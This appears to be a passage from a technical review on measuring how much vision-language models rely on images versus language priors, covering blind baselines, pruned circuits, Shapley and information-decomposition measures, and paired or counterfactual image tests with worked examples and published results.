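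One redundant item asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with Wyoming highlighted. Someone who knows the capital can answer from the question alone, or from the map and a list of cities. Another asks which object has a green blanket on its back, and the options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building. The picture shows mounted riders, but "horse" is the only sensible answer even without it.

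Comparing the models' accuracy across the four conditions gave the same label as people for 41.5% of questions, compared with 25% for a random choice. The researchers' method, which combines the models' answers with an estimate of where the information lies and adjusts for each model's ability and each question's difficulty, reached 61.3%. It still disagreed with people on more than a third of questions. The human labels aren't perfect either, since a model may know patterns in the options that people don't notice. So if one model gets a question wrong without the image, that isn't enough to show that the question needs the image.

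### How much of the image's gain survives pruning

An invented example shows why a blind baseline changes the meaning of preserved accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. The full model gets $F = 850$ right with the image and $B = 700$ right without it, and a pruned model gets $P = 830$ right with the image. The usual figure is the share of accuracy retained, $P/F$, which is 97.6%. The share of the image's gain that survives is

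$$\frac{P - B}{F - B} = \frac{830 - 700}{850 - 700} = \frac{130}{150} \approx 87\%$$

Here the two figures lead to similar conclusions. A smaller circuit that gets 720 right retains 85% of the accuracy, which sounds respectable for a heavily pruned model, but it retains only 20 of the 150 extra correct answers, or 13% of the gain.

The formula works only if the pruned model would also get 700 right without the image, and it may not. If the full model refused many questions when blind and pruning removed the parts that made it refuse, the pruned model might get 810 right without the image. The image would then add only 20 correct answers, not the 130 given by the formula. Pruning can also damage the model's general knowledge, which could lower its blind score. If the pruned model got 600 right blind and 830 with the image, it would depend on the image more than the full model does. The pruned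 model therefore needs its own blind run, with the same prompts and the same way of withholding the image.

Total scores also don't show which questions the pruned model gets right. The full model answers 700 questions correctly without the image and 850 with it, but the 700 may not all be among the 850, because an image can mislead as well as help. The next table divides the same 1,000 questions by how the full model did on them and compares two pruned models that both answer 830 correctly with the image.

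| Full model | Questions | Pruned model A correct | Pruned model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the image | 640 | 630 | 640 |
| Right only with the image | 210 | 170 | 100 |
| Right only without the image | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong both ways | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 | 830 |

Models A and B both have a retained gain of 87%. But an item-by-item comparison shows that model A keeps 81% of the answers for which the full model needed the image, while model B keeps only 48%. Model B makes up the difference on other questions, mostly ones where the image had misled the full model, so it behaves more like the full model without the image.

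Some of the 210 questions will be in the set by luck, so the researcher should repeat the runs with the options shuffled to see which answers are stable. Circuits like those of Shijo and colleagues always choose the option with the highest probability, so repeating the runs unchanged would give the same answers.

The calculation also needs a gain large enough to measure. In the example, the gain of 150 is the difference between 210 questions and 60, and its standard error is about 16 questions. If the image had added only 12 correct answers in 1,000, as in MedXpertQA-MM, and a similar number of answers had changed in each direction, the standard error would be larger than the gain. The retained share could then take almost any value, including a negative one.

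### What a blind score leaves undecided

A high blind score doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. On the Wyoming question, a model could read the map in the ordinary test and recall the capital in the blind test, and be right both times. In a real example from Meivar and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.6 answered 331 questions about objects in cluttered scenes and was right 13.6% of the time with the photograph and 14.0% without it. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% when all but a random patch of each photograph was covered in grey, which should have made no difference if the model had been ignoring the photographs. Some of that drop may come from refusals, but even a refusal shows that the picture affected the output.

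A model given the image may still not use it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a model can produce a mirage even when the real image is present, and that nobody can detect this from its answers alone. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models scored 34–38% without images across twelve benchmarks, and 48–65% of their answers stayed the same as grey squares covered a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the image. The models may have ignored the image on those questions, or the uncovered part may have been enough to answer them.

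A low blind score is more informative. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduced a benchmark on which six open models scored roughly 1–9% without the image. On its easiest questions, they scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it. If a pruned model kept its accuracy on these questions but failed them without the image, it would have to be getting some information from the image.

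The blind run wouldn't show how information from the image reached the answer, because withholding the image blocks every route at once, whether through the question tokens, directly to the answer position, or into the deeper layers of a model with DeepStack. It also wouldn't show what the image contributed. A model that needs the photograph only to recognise a banana, and takes the colour from its prior, would fail the blind run too.

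Training experiments also show that a model's improvement can depend on having an image even when the model hasn't learned to read images better. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained a small model on geometry problems, with diagrams in one condition and without them in another. On a test with diagrams, the version trained with them gained 23.8 points and the version trained without them gained 13.7. On the same test without diagrams, neither gained more than 5 points. The version trained without diagrams therefore improved almost only when it was tested with them, though it can't have learned this from diagrams. Conversely, a pruned model might lose answers that depend on the image because pruning damaged its reasoning, while its ability to read the image stayed intact.

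## Measuring how much each modality contributes

To learn how the image and the text work together, researchers need the model's accuracy with the image alone and with neither input, as well as its accuracy in a blind run, which uses only the text. Many measures reduce such results to one number, such as the share of an answer that comes from the image. Two models can have the same share even if removing the image would barely lower one model's accuracy but reduce the other's to chance.

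Two invented cases with yes/no questions show how modalities can contribute redundantly or synergistically. In the redundant case, the question is always "Is the banana yellow?", but the caption describing the fruit varies. The model is right 50% of the time with neither caption nor photograph, 80% with either one alone and 85% with both. In the synergistic case, there is no caption. Half the questions ask whether the banana is yellow and half ask whether it is green, and half the photographs show each colour. Neither the question nor the photograph is useful alone, so accuracy stays at 50% until the model has both, when it rises to 90%.

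Let $v(S)$ be the score when the model has the inputs in $S$. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, split the gain from the image $I$ and the text $T$ into two main effects and an interaction:

$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing)$$

$$\Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is negative when the inputs can replace each other and positive when each depends on the other. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, give each player its average contribution over all the orders in which players could join. With the two inputs as players, each gets its main effect plus half the interaction.

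| | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of the image | 0.30 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | +0.40 |
| Shapley value of the image | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Image's share of the Shapley total | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy lost without the image | 0.05 | 0.40 |

A pruned circuit that scored 80% in the synergistic case would have to be using the image, but in the redundant case it could reach the same score from the captions alone. The Shapley shares don't show this difference because they divide the interaction equally.

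Something like the redundant case occurs in real models. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models on questions about subjects, such as a barking dog, that a video, a sound recording and a text all presented. People could identify the subject from any one of the three about 94% of the time. Replacing one of the three with material about something else lowered the models' accuracy by nine points on average. Replacing the text lowered it by 19.5 points, and replacing the video by only 6.1. The small drop for video doesn't prove that the models ignored it, since the sound and the text still supported the right answer.

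### Shuffling the images

The Perceptual Score measures how much accuracy a model loses when each question gets an image from a randomly chosen example. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, define it as

$$P_V = \frac{\mathrm{Acc} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}}{Z}$$

They suggest two choices for $Z$. The first is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which helps compare tasks. The second is the model's own accuracy, which helps compare models on one task. If shuffling the image affected the model exactly as removing it does, the first choice would give scores of 10% in the redundant case and 80% in the synergistic case, and the second would give 6% and 44%.

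VQA-CP is a benchmark whose test answers follow different patterns from its training answers. On its yes/no questions, a model called CSS scored 83.1% with the right images and 82.5% with shuffled ones, while an older model, LMH, scored 73.8% and 60.5%. CSS was more accurate but depended far less on the images.

Gat and colleagues traced this to the way CSS was trained. CSS trains on extra examples in which objects or words are masked and the answers changed, which also evens out the number of "yes" and "no" answers. For questions beginning with "do", the correct answer in the test set is always "yes", and CSS answered "yes" 99% of the time, compared with 42% for LMH. They then trained LMH on the samples from CSS without changing any image or question. LMH's overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost the 57.9% that CSS achieved. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded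 that CSS made better use of the images.

The score has three weaknesses. First, shuffling can pair "What colour is the banana?" with a photograph of a bus, a combination the model would not normally receive. Second, the new image may come from an example with the same correct answer or a different one, and *SHAPE* (2022) points out that these two kinds of swap push the score in opposite directions and can cancel out. Third, the score counts only changes between right and wrong answers. If a model calls a green banana "blue" and then answers "yellow" when given the bus, the image has changed its answer, but the score records no contribution because both answers are wrong.

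### Removing the interaction

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, ask whether a model's accuracy depends on combining text and image, or whether adding a separate score for each would do as well. Their method, EMAP, runs the model on every pairing of the $N$ texts and $N$ images in a test set. It then replaces the model's score $f$ for each answer with the closest sum of a text score and an image score:

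$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

The first term is this text's average score over all images, the second is this image's average score over all texts, and the third subtracts the overall average that both contain. If accuracy falls, the model was combining the inputs in a way that a sum of separate text and image terms cannot reproduce.

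Replacing LXMERT, an early vision-language model, with its EMAP version lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. On six of seven other tasks, mostly about social media posts, the best model lost almost no accuracy. Its answers matched those of its EMAP version more than 95% of the time on average, about as often as two copies of a model trained from different random seeds agree. Some of these models had beaten a simple additive model, but EMAP showed that the extra accuracy did not come from interactions between text and image.

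Unchanged accuracy under EMAP doesn't mean that the model ignores the image, because EMAP keeps the image score. In the redundant case, a model that adds the evidence from the caption to the evidence from the photograph could keep its 85% accuracy, despite the interaction of −0.25 in accuracy. In the synergistic case, accuracy would fall to about 50%. The photograph of a green banana supports "yes" for one question and "no" for the other, so no fixed image score suits both.

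The method needs $N^2$ runs for $N$ examples. Hessel and Lee used random subsets of 500 examples for LXMERT, so each subset took 250,000 runs. The method also requires each answer option to mean the same thing for every question. Shijo and colleagues use lettered options, and averaging the score for "A" over different questions would mix unrelated answers. To use the method with them, a researcher would have to give every question the same options in the same order.

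### Dividing up one prediction

MM-SHAP measures how far parts of the text and image move a particular prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, developed it because accuracy can't reveal image use when the answer is wrong. They treat each text token and each patch of the image as a player. If $\mathrm{val}(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are visible, the Shapley value of part $j$ among $n$ parts is

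$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[\mathrm{val}(S \cup \{j\}) - \mathrm{val}(S)\right]$$

The text's share is then

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

Parcalabescu and Frank hide words by replacing them with a mask token and hide image patches by turning them black. Calculating the contribution of each word or patch exactly would require running the model on every subset of these parts, so they sample $2p+1$ subsets for $p$ parts. This takes about 80 runs for a typical caption and its image.

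They first applied it to encoders, an older kind of model that scores whether a caption fits an image or picks an answer from a list. On matching images and captions, the text's share was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and 57–64% for four versions of ALBEF. On VQA v2, LXMERT's text share was 51.5%, which suggests that it relies on text and image about equally. Its Perceptual Score had suggested that text matters more, since shuffling the questions lowered accuracy by 41.6 points and shuffling the images lowered it by 32.5. Both results can hold because shuffling the questions can make a model lose more correct answers even if words and image patches move its output by similar amounts.

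In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended the measure to decoders, which generate answers word by word, as today's vision-language models do. They normalised the Shapley values for each generated token and averaged them over the answer. On 100 VQA questions, the text's share ranged from 85% for mPLUG-Owl3 to 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral.

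The model uses the question to determine what to look for, so masking the question's words can change an answer that rests entirely on the photograph. The 97% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of answers that come from a language prior. A test by Hasić and colleagues also casts doubt on the scale itself. They trained a classifier on top of Gemma-3-4B to name the digit in an image and ignore a number in the accompanying text. MM-SHAP attributed 55% of the contribution to the text and ranked the image first for only 28% of inputs. For a classifier that used only the text, it ranked the text first for 97% of inputs.

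Taking absolute values may contribute to such errors. If one patch raises the probability of "yellow" by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their net effect is zero, but MM-SHAP adds 0.4 to the image's total. Random error from sampling the subsets also adds to the total, even for a part that has no effect. Parcalabescu and Frank expect this error to average out over a dataset, but positive and negative errors don't cancel once the values lose their signs.

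### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition separates what the image and the text contribute alone from what they contribute together. It starts from the mutual information between the model's inputs and its answer $A$, which is how much the image $V$ and text $T$ reduce our uncertainty about the answer the model will give. It divides this amount into four parts:

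$$I(V,T;A) = R + U_V + U_T + S$$

Redundant information $R$ is available from either input, unique information $U_V$ or $U_T$ is available from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ requires both. In the synergistic banana case, if the model's errors are random, all 0.53 bits are synergy. In the redundant case, the four accuracies are not enough to calculate $R$, $U_V$, $U_T$ and $S$, which also depend on how often the caption and the photograph both mislead the model at the same time.

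Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers need one more definition. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, use one that considers every distribution $Q$ in which the image has its true relationship to the answer and the text has its true relationship to the answer, but the two inputs may be paired differently. Synergy is the amount by which the real information exceeds the smallest total among these distributions:

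$$S = I(V,T;A) - \min_Q I_Q(V,T;A)$$

These definitions imply that $I(A;V \mid T) = U_V + S$. When $T$ is the question, this quantity determines how closely a text-only circuit can copy the full model. Such a circuit can reproduce the redundant information and the text's unique information, but it must lose the image's unique information, $U_V$, and the synergistic information, $S$.

Xiu and colleagues estimated the four parts for 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They summarised each image and each text by the average of its token vectors. To find what a model would answer from the image or the text alone, they replaced the token vectors of the other input with random noise that had the same mean and spread. The estimate uses the model's answers, not the correct ones. The table shows rank correlations between the parts and other results across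 the 26 models.

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE (object presence) | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot (hallucination) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA (medicine) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Models with more synergy on MMBench and POPE were usually more accurate and lost more accuracy without the image. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, synergy was lower, the text's unique information was higher, and both were only modestly related to accuracy. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found broadly the same pattern in 20 models on six benchmarks. The POPE results suggest that a circuit would struggle to match the full model there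 without the image. Preserved accuracy on PMC-VQA is weaker evidence that a circuit uses the image.

Redundant information and the image's unique information were small throughout. This may be partly because Xiu and colleagues replaced the question with noise in their image-only runs, so the model had no question to answer, however well it processed the image. Nearly everything the image contributes then counts as synergy, which would also help explain why synergy so closely tracks the accuracy lost without the image.

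A decomposition based only on which inputs and answers occur together also can't always show which input the model used. If the captions always match the photographs, an answer that the model computes from the caption alone is equally predictable from the photograph, so the decomposition counts the information as redundant. The noise runs partly avoid this problem because they change what the model receives. Xiu and colleagues still describe their results as associations rather than a full causal account.

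Counting the attention heads or edges that survive pruning at image positions would be a poor way to measure the image's contribution, because the number of connections differs from the amount of information they carry. Xiu and colleagues place Gemma 3 among the model families that rely more on unique text information and less on synergy. Yet in the pruning study by Shijo and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B was the model whose circuits kept attention heads at image positions on every benchmark.

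When Xiu and colleagues converted the hidden states of intermediate layers into answers, synergy usually emerged in the middle to late layers. In the LLaVA models that Zhang and colleagues studied, however, image information was already moving into the question tokens in the lowest layers. Image information may therefore be present in the hidden states for many layers before it affects the answer.

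In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) turn the decomposition back into a single number. They apply it to a model's internal vectors and define the image's contribution as $U_V/(U_V + U_T)$. By this measure, the text's share for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA was 59%, far below the 85–97% that MM-SHAP gave four other decoders of the same size. The formula leaves out synergy and redundancy. In the synergistic banana case, both unique terms are zero, so the share is undefined, even though the model can only guess without the image.

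For models that process video and sound, Fang, Zhang and colleagues keep the text fixed in every run, because it sets the task, and decompose only what the video and sound add. If the only other input is an image, this leaves $I(A;V \mid T)$, a single number that measures how much a model's answers depend on the image, but only for a given population of questions and images. It doesn't show whether the image supplied the right evidence.

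### Choosing what to compare the image with

All these measures need a replacement for the missing input, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. Replacing a photo of a yellow banana with a photo of another yellow banana will make the image seem to contribute nothing to the answer "yellow", while using a photo of a green banana may make it seem to contribute everything. Black patches and random noise are unlike natural inputs, just as they are in a blind run.

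Hasić and colleagues' method, counterfactual modality attribution, searches for edits to the inputs that change the model's answer. Generative models propose edits to the image and the text, and the search favours small ones that make the original answer less likely. The researchers then run the model on all four combinations of original and edited inputs and put its log-odds for the original answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, into the formulas for the main effects and the interaction. If the model still answers "yellow" when the banana in the photograph is made green, but changes its answer when "banana" is replaced with "lime" in the question, the text's main effect will be large and the image's small.

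The method ranked the right modality first for all 100 inputs to the image-only classifier and all 100 inputs to the text-only one. For the image-only classifier, it gave the image 87.7% of the total magnitude. InterSHAP, which also separates out the interaction between modalities, did equally well. In another experiment, Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier to label chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal and stamped a hospital's mark on some of the abnormal images. The image's average share was 18.8% without the mark and 77.7% when the classifier followed the mark despite contrary evidence. A large contribution from the image can therefore come from a visual shortcut unrelated to the disease.

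They also tried the method on a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, with 47 dermatology cases. The image's share fell from 41.8% for cases with the shortest descriptions to 16.1% for those with the longest, and the text's share rose from 29.8% to 52.7%. The true shares are unknown here, but the direction is plausible because longer descriptions give the model more information.

These percentages again use absolute values, so the redundant banana case would be 35% image, 35% text and 29% interaction, which would not show that the interaction was negative. Hasić and colleagues keep the signed values for their own analysis. They point out that the attributions depend on which edits the search finds and that most of their evidence comes from classifiers with planted shortcuts. The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, which would be slow for thousands of questions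 and several candidate circuits.

### Before and after pruning

A researcher would apply these measures to pruning by running the full model and the circuit on the same questions, with the same replacements for missing inputs. The next table shows the redundant case again, with a full model and three invented circuits that all score 80%.

| | Neither | Image | Caption | Both | Interaction | Image's Shapley share | Lost without the image |
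|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.25 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Circuit A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Circuit B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Circuit C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 50% | 0.05 |

Circuit A no longer uses the image, circuit B no longer uses the caption, and circuit C still uses both, much as the full model does. Accuracy with both inputs can't distinguish them, but the drop in accuracy when the image is removed can. This drop is 0.05 for the full model and 0.30 for circuit B, although circuit B reads the image no better. The drop is larger only because circuit B can no longer fall back on the caption. If pruning makes a model appear more dependent on the image, the researcher should therefore check whether its accuracy with the image alone has improved.

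In partial information decomposition, a fall in the image's unique information plus synergy ($U_V + S$) would mean the circuit's answers depend less on the image. If synergy fell and the text's unique information rose, that would suggest the circuit relies more on its language prior. A circuit meant to explain the full model should show little of either change.

Pruning could also distort the measurements. The fixed means in a circuit come from ordinary inputs, so replacing the photograph with noise may disturb the circuit more than it disturbs the full model. Xiu and colleagues treat the model as completely uncertain whenever its total score for the answer options falls below a threshold. A pruned model that gave more probability to words outside the options could fall below that threshold and appear to have lost information it still had. Fang, Zhang and colleagues instead move such answers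 gradually towards uncertainty, which at least avoids a sudden jump. Repeating the estimate with several thresholds and kinds of replacement would show whether a change depends on these choices.

None of the studies behind these measures and results applied them to a circuit before and after pruning. In the closest comparison, Fang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one with equal weight on every example and one with more weight on examples where combining image and text seemed likely to help. On MMStar, a general benchmark, the second version had more synergy (73.9% of the total information, compared with 67.5%) and was 2.3 points more accurate. In Gemma3-12B, synergy hardly differed between the two versions, but the second was 1.9 points less accurate on MMStar. Accuracy can therefore change while synergy stays almost the same, so a pruning study would need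 to report both.

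## Testing with changed images

A blind run can't show whether a model reads the banana's colour or only recognises the fruit. To test this, researchers can keep the question but change the image so that the right answer changes, for example by replacing a yellow banana with a green one.

### Two images for each question

In an early test with changed images, *Yin and Yang* (2015), people rearranged clipart scenes until the answer to a yes/no question flipped, which produced 5,328 new scenes for the test set. Editing real photographs this finely was not practical at the time, so *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) built VQA v2 from existing ones. For each question and photograph in the original VQA dataset, a worker received 24 similar photographs and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the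 question about the new photograph.

A model that receives only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get one wrong. Pairs balance the answers separately for each question. If only the total number of "yes" and "no" answers were balanced, the wording could still predict the answer. In the original dataset, the answer to questions starting "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time.

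In 2016, a network trained on the original data and given only the question scored 48.2% on the original questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones. Its score didn't fall further because it could still be right about one photograph in each pair. HieCoAtt, a leading model of the time that also had the image, scored 50.3% on the balanced questions. But it was right about both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. Training on balanced data raised the first figure to 17.7% and lowered the second to 49.4%.

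Workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions. Goyal and colleagues give the example "What color is the banana?", because bananas of other colours are rare. For about 9% of questions, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. A search through natural photographs is therefore most likely to fail for the questions with the strongest priors, where a text-only shortcut would work best.

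### Credit only when both answers are right

Paired scoring gives a model credit only when it answers correctly for both images in a pair. *Same Reward, Different Skills* proves that a model that ignores the image scores zero if the text is the same for both images, no answer is acceptable for both, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. Results in *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) match the proof. Without an image, four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, each scored exactly 50% on two-option questions about pairs of images with opposite answers, and none ever answered correctly for both images in a pair.

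Random guessing does better than always giving the same answer when both questions in a pair must be right and their answers are opposite. *VLM2-Bench* (2025) calculates the chance rate for a pair of true/false questions as ½ × ½, or 25%. More generally, a model that ignores the image and answers "yes" at random with probability $p$ gets both questions right in a pair with one "yes" and one "no" answer with probability $p(1-p)$.

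| How the model answers without using the image | Accuracy per image | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| "Yes" 90% of the time, at random | 50% | 9% |
| "Yes" half the time, at random | 50% | 25% |

Accuracy per image also limits pair accuracy. If a test set is made up entirely of pairs and a model is right about a share $a$ of the images, its pair accuracy must lie between $2a - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and $a$. A pruned model that scores 95% per image must get at least 90% of the pairs right. At 60%, its pair accuracy could be from 20% to 60%, so the researcher has to measure it directly.

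Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, applied paired scoring to 24 models and 687 pairs of puzzle-like images, with questions on features such as counts, positions and the path of a line. They also report a collapse rate, which is the share of pairs where the model gave the same answer to both images, counting only pairs where it was right at least once.

Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models that Shijo and colleagues pruned, answered correctly for 36.8% of the images but for both images in only 17.6% of the pairs, and its collapse rate was 52.7%. These figures imply that it got exactly one image right in about 38% of pairs, and that it repeated its answer in roughly three quarters of those. Newer and larger models did much better. GPT-5.5 got 78.6% of the pairs right with a collapse rate of 5.8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 81.2% right with a collapse rate of 7.3%.

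A model can have a low collapse rate and still answer wrongly. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest rate, 2.9%, but solved only 41.6% of the pairs. The two images also need to be tested in separate conversations. When Qwen3.6-Plus received them one after the other in the same conversation, it repeated its first answer far more often, and its pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3%.

### Four kinds of change

Researchers can change the image in several ways, or change only the words. Each kind of change rules out a different explanation of the model's answers.

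| Change | Example | Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image swap | bananas replaced with cherries | the answer changes | the image has no effect | which part of the image matters |
| Minimal edit of the queried object | a red mug made green | the answer becomes "green" | the surroundings or the kind of object decide | traces of editing |
| Image that contradicts common knowledge | a yellow banana made blue | the answer becomes "blue" | the language prior supplies the answer | whether ordinary images have the same effect |
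| Rewording that weakens the prior | same photograph, different caption | the wrong answer becomes right | the model can't get the answer from this image | whether the new words suggest the answer |

A random swap needs no editing, and Shijo and colleagues use swaps to train and test their circuits. But a swap changes everything in the image, so a model that only recognises the new fruit and recalls its usual colour will also change its answer.

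Meivar and colleagues tried a more controlled swap in their study of object sizes. They covered a photograph in grey except for the object the question asked about, then uncovered a different object instead and kept the question the same. Accuracy clearly fell for 8 of the 12 models, by 20.3 points for Qwen3-VL-235B. Most of the models were therefore using the visible object, though perhaps only to recognise what kind of thing it was. The researchers also warn that an answer may stay the same only because other cues support it.

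A minimal edit avoids much of this ambiguity. Mugs have no usual colour, so a model that correctly changes its answer from "red" to "green" when a mug is recoloured can't have guessed the colour from the fact that it's a mug. But some models change their answers after almost any disturbance. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues also made edits of the same size in parts of the image that didn't affect the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 81% and 40%, so much of its apparent sensitivity to the evidence may be instability.

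### When the image contradicts common knowledge

*Pixels Versus Priors* tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on Visual CounterFact, a dataset of 575 image pairs for colour and 877 for size. For the colour pairs, the researchers changed an object's hue but kept its texture and shading, making a strawberry blue, for example. For the size pairs, they resized two objects so that, for example, a fly was bigger than a strawberry. They then asked the models about either "this" strawberry or "most" strawberries. The table gives accuracy on the colour questions in percent.

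| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", changed colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", changed colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

On the "this" questions, changing the colour barely affected accuracy, and most mistakes were between similar colours, such as gold for orange. The paper doesn't use paired scoring, but the first two columns imply a minimum paired score. LLaVA-NeXT was wrong about 17.9% of the original images and 18.3% of the changed ones, so it must have been right about both in at least 63.8% of pairs. The minimum is about 69% for the other two models, and a model that ignored the image could not come close to any of these scores.

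The models made the opposite error on the "most" questions, often giving the colour in the image when the right answer was the usual colour, whatever the image showed. A change in the answer is therefore evidence of correct image use only if the question is about the image.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) made the prior stronger by putting a statement that suggests the usual answer before each question. Its benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions with three generated images each, giving 900 combinations. One image matches the usual answer, and the other two, such as an image of a ring-shaped football, require answers that would be very unlikely from the text alone. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer for all three, so it could be right about at most a third of the combinations. People scored about 98%, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024,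 scored 66.17%. GPT-4o therefore used the images for many of the questions, but it was much less reliable than people when the images conflicted with the text.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each wrong answer was the one the prior would suggest. Their PriVE-Bench contains 722 original images and 1,469 changed ones, such as animals with an unexpected number of wings. Average accuracy fell for all eight models they tested. Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 81.3% on the originals to 31.6% on the changed images, and gave the answer suggested by the prior 66.2% of the time. GPT-5's results varied widely between domains.

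| Domain | Original images: correct (%) | Changed images: correct (%) | Changed images: followed the prior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of expected parts | 97.1 | 57.7 | 36.5 |
| Counting | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Fashion logos and patterns | 67.8 | 44.3 | 54.5 |
| Common objects | 72.6 | 85.1 | 14.5 |
| Brain scans | 60.8 | 31.5 | 66.3 |
| Average | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 |

GPT-5 nearly always miscounted when the number was unexpected, but it did better on changed images of common objects than on the originals. A model's success at following the image on colours is little evidence that it will do so on counts, so a pruning study needs changed images that test the same ability as its benchmark.

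The prompts also help explain why these results are much worse than those for Visual CounterFact. Sun and colleagues stated the usual expectation before asking the question and turned off extended reasoning where possible. They describe this as a stress test, so the 31.6-point drop for GPT-5 doesn't measure how often it would ignore an image in ordinary use.

In another condition, the models received the original and changed images together and had to compare them, which raised GPT-5's accuracy by 7.8 points. The second image gives the model extra evidence, so this isn't paired scoring.

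### Keeping the image and changing the words

When a model outputs "yellow" for a photograph of a blue banana, it may have failed to detect the colour, or it may have detected the colour but still answered from the prior. One way to distinguish these explanations is to weaken the prior and keep the photograph the same. In the two-node example, this would mean switching off the text route and leaving the image route on.

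In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang and colleagues tested how models complete captions with a missing word. Their score for the prior compares the probabilities of a wrong word and the right one given the text alone. They selected captions for which the model had correctly answered several yes/no questions about the relevant details of the photograph. Even on these captions, all five models were less accurate when the score was 0.99 or higher, by 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

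They then reworded captions to lower the score without changing the meaning, and kept only versions for which the model still answered the yes/no questions correctly. This gave 100 pairs of captions for each model. One caption describes a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her ___". The model answered "nose", but when the ending became "holding in front of her ___", it correctly answered "face".

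This example is less convincing than it seems, because the model might have made the same switch without the photograph. The score for "nose" fell from 0.998 to 0.148, so the new text alone favoured "face" by almost six to one. In a better example, a man in a pool of water holds up a child, and the model first answered "tube". Moving the blank to the end of the sentence lowered the score for "tube" only from 0.953 to 0.867. The text alone still favoured "tube" over "child" by more than six to one, but the model now answered "child", so the photograph must have contributed.

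Each reworded question therefore needs its own blind run. Fang and colleagues present their pairs to show that such cases exist, not to estimate how common they are. They also point out that rewording changes the sentence's form as well as the strength of the prior, so the prior may not be the only cause.

### Objections to changed images

Editing can leave traces that give away the answer. Suppose every edited photograph in a test shows a banana that isn't yellow, and the question is "Is the banana yellow?" A model could get every pair right by answering "no" whenever it detects editing, without reading the colour. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out such effects in their images.

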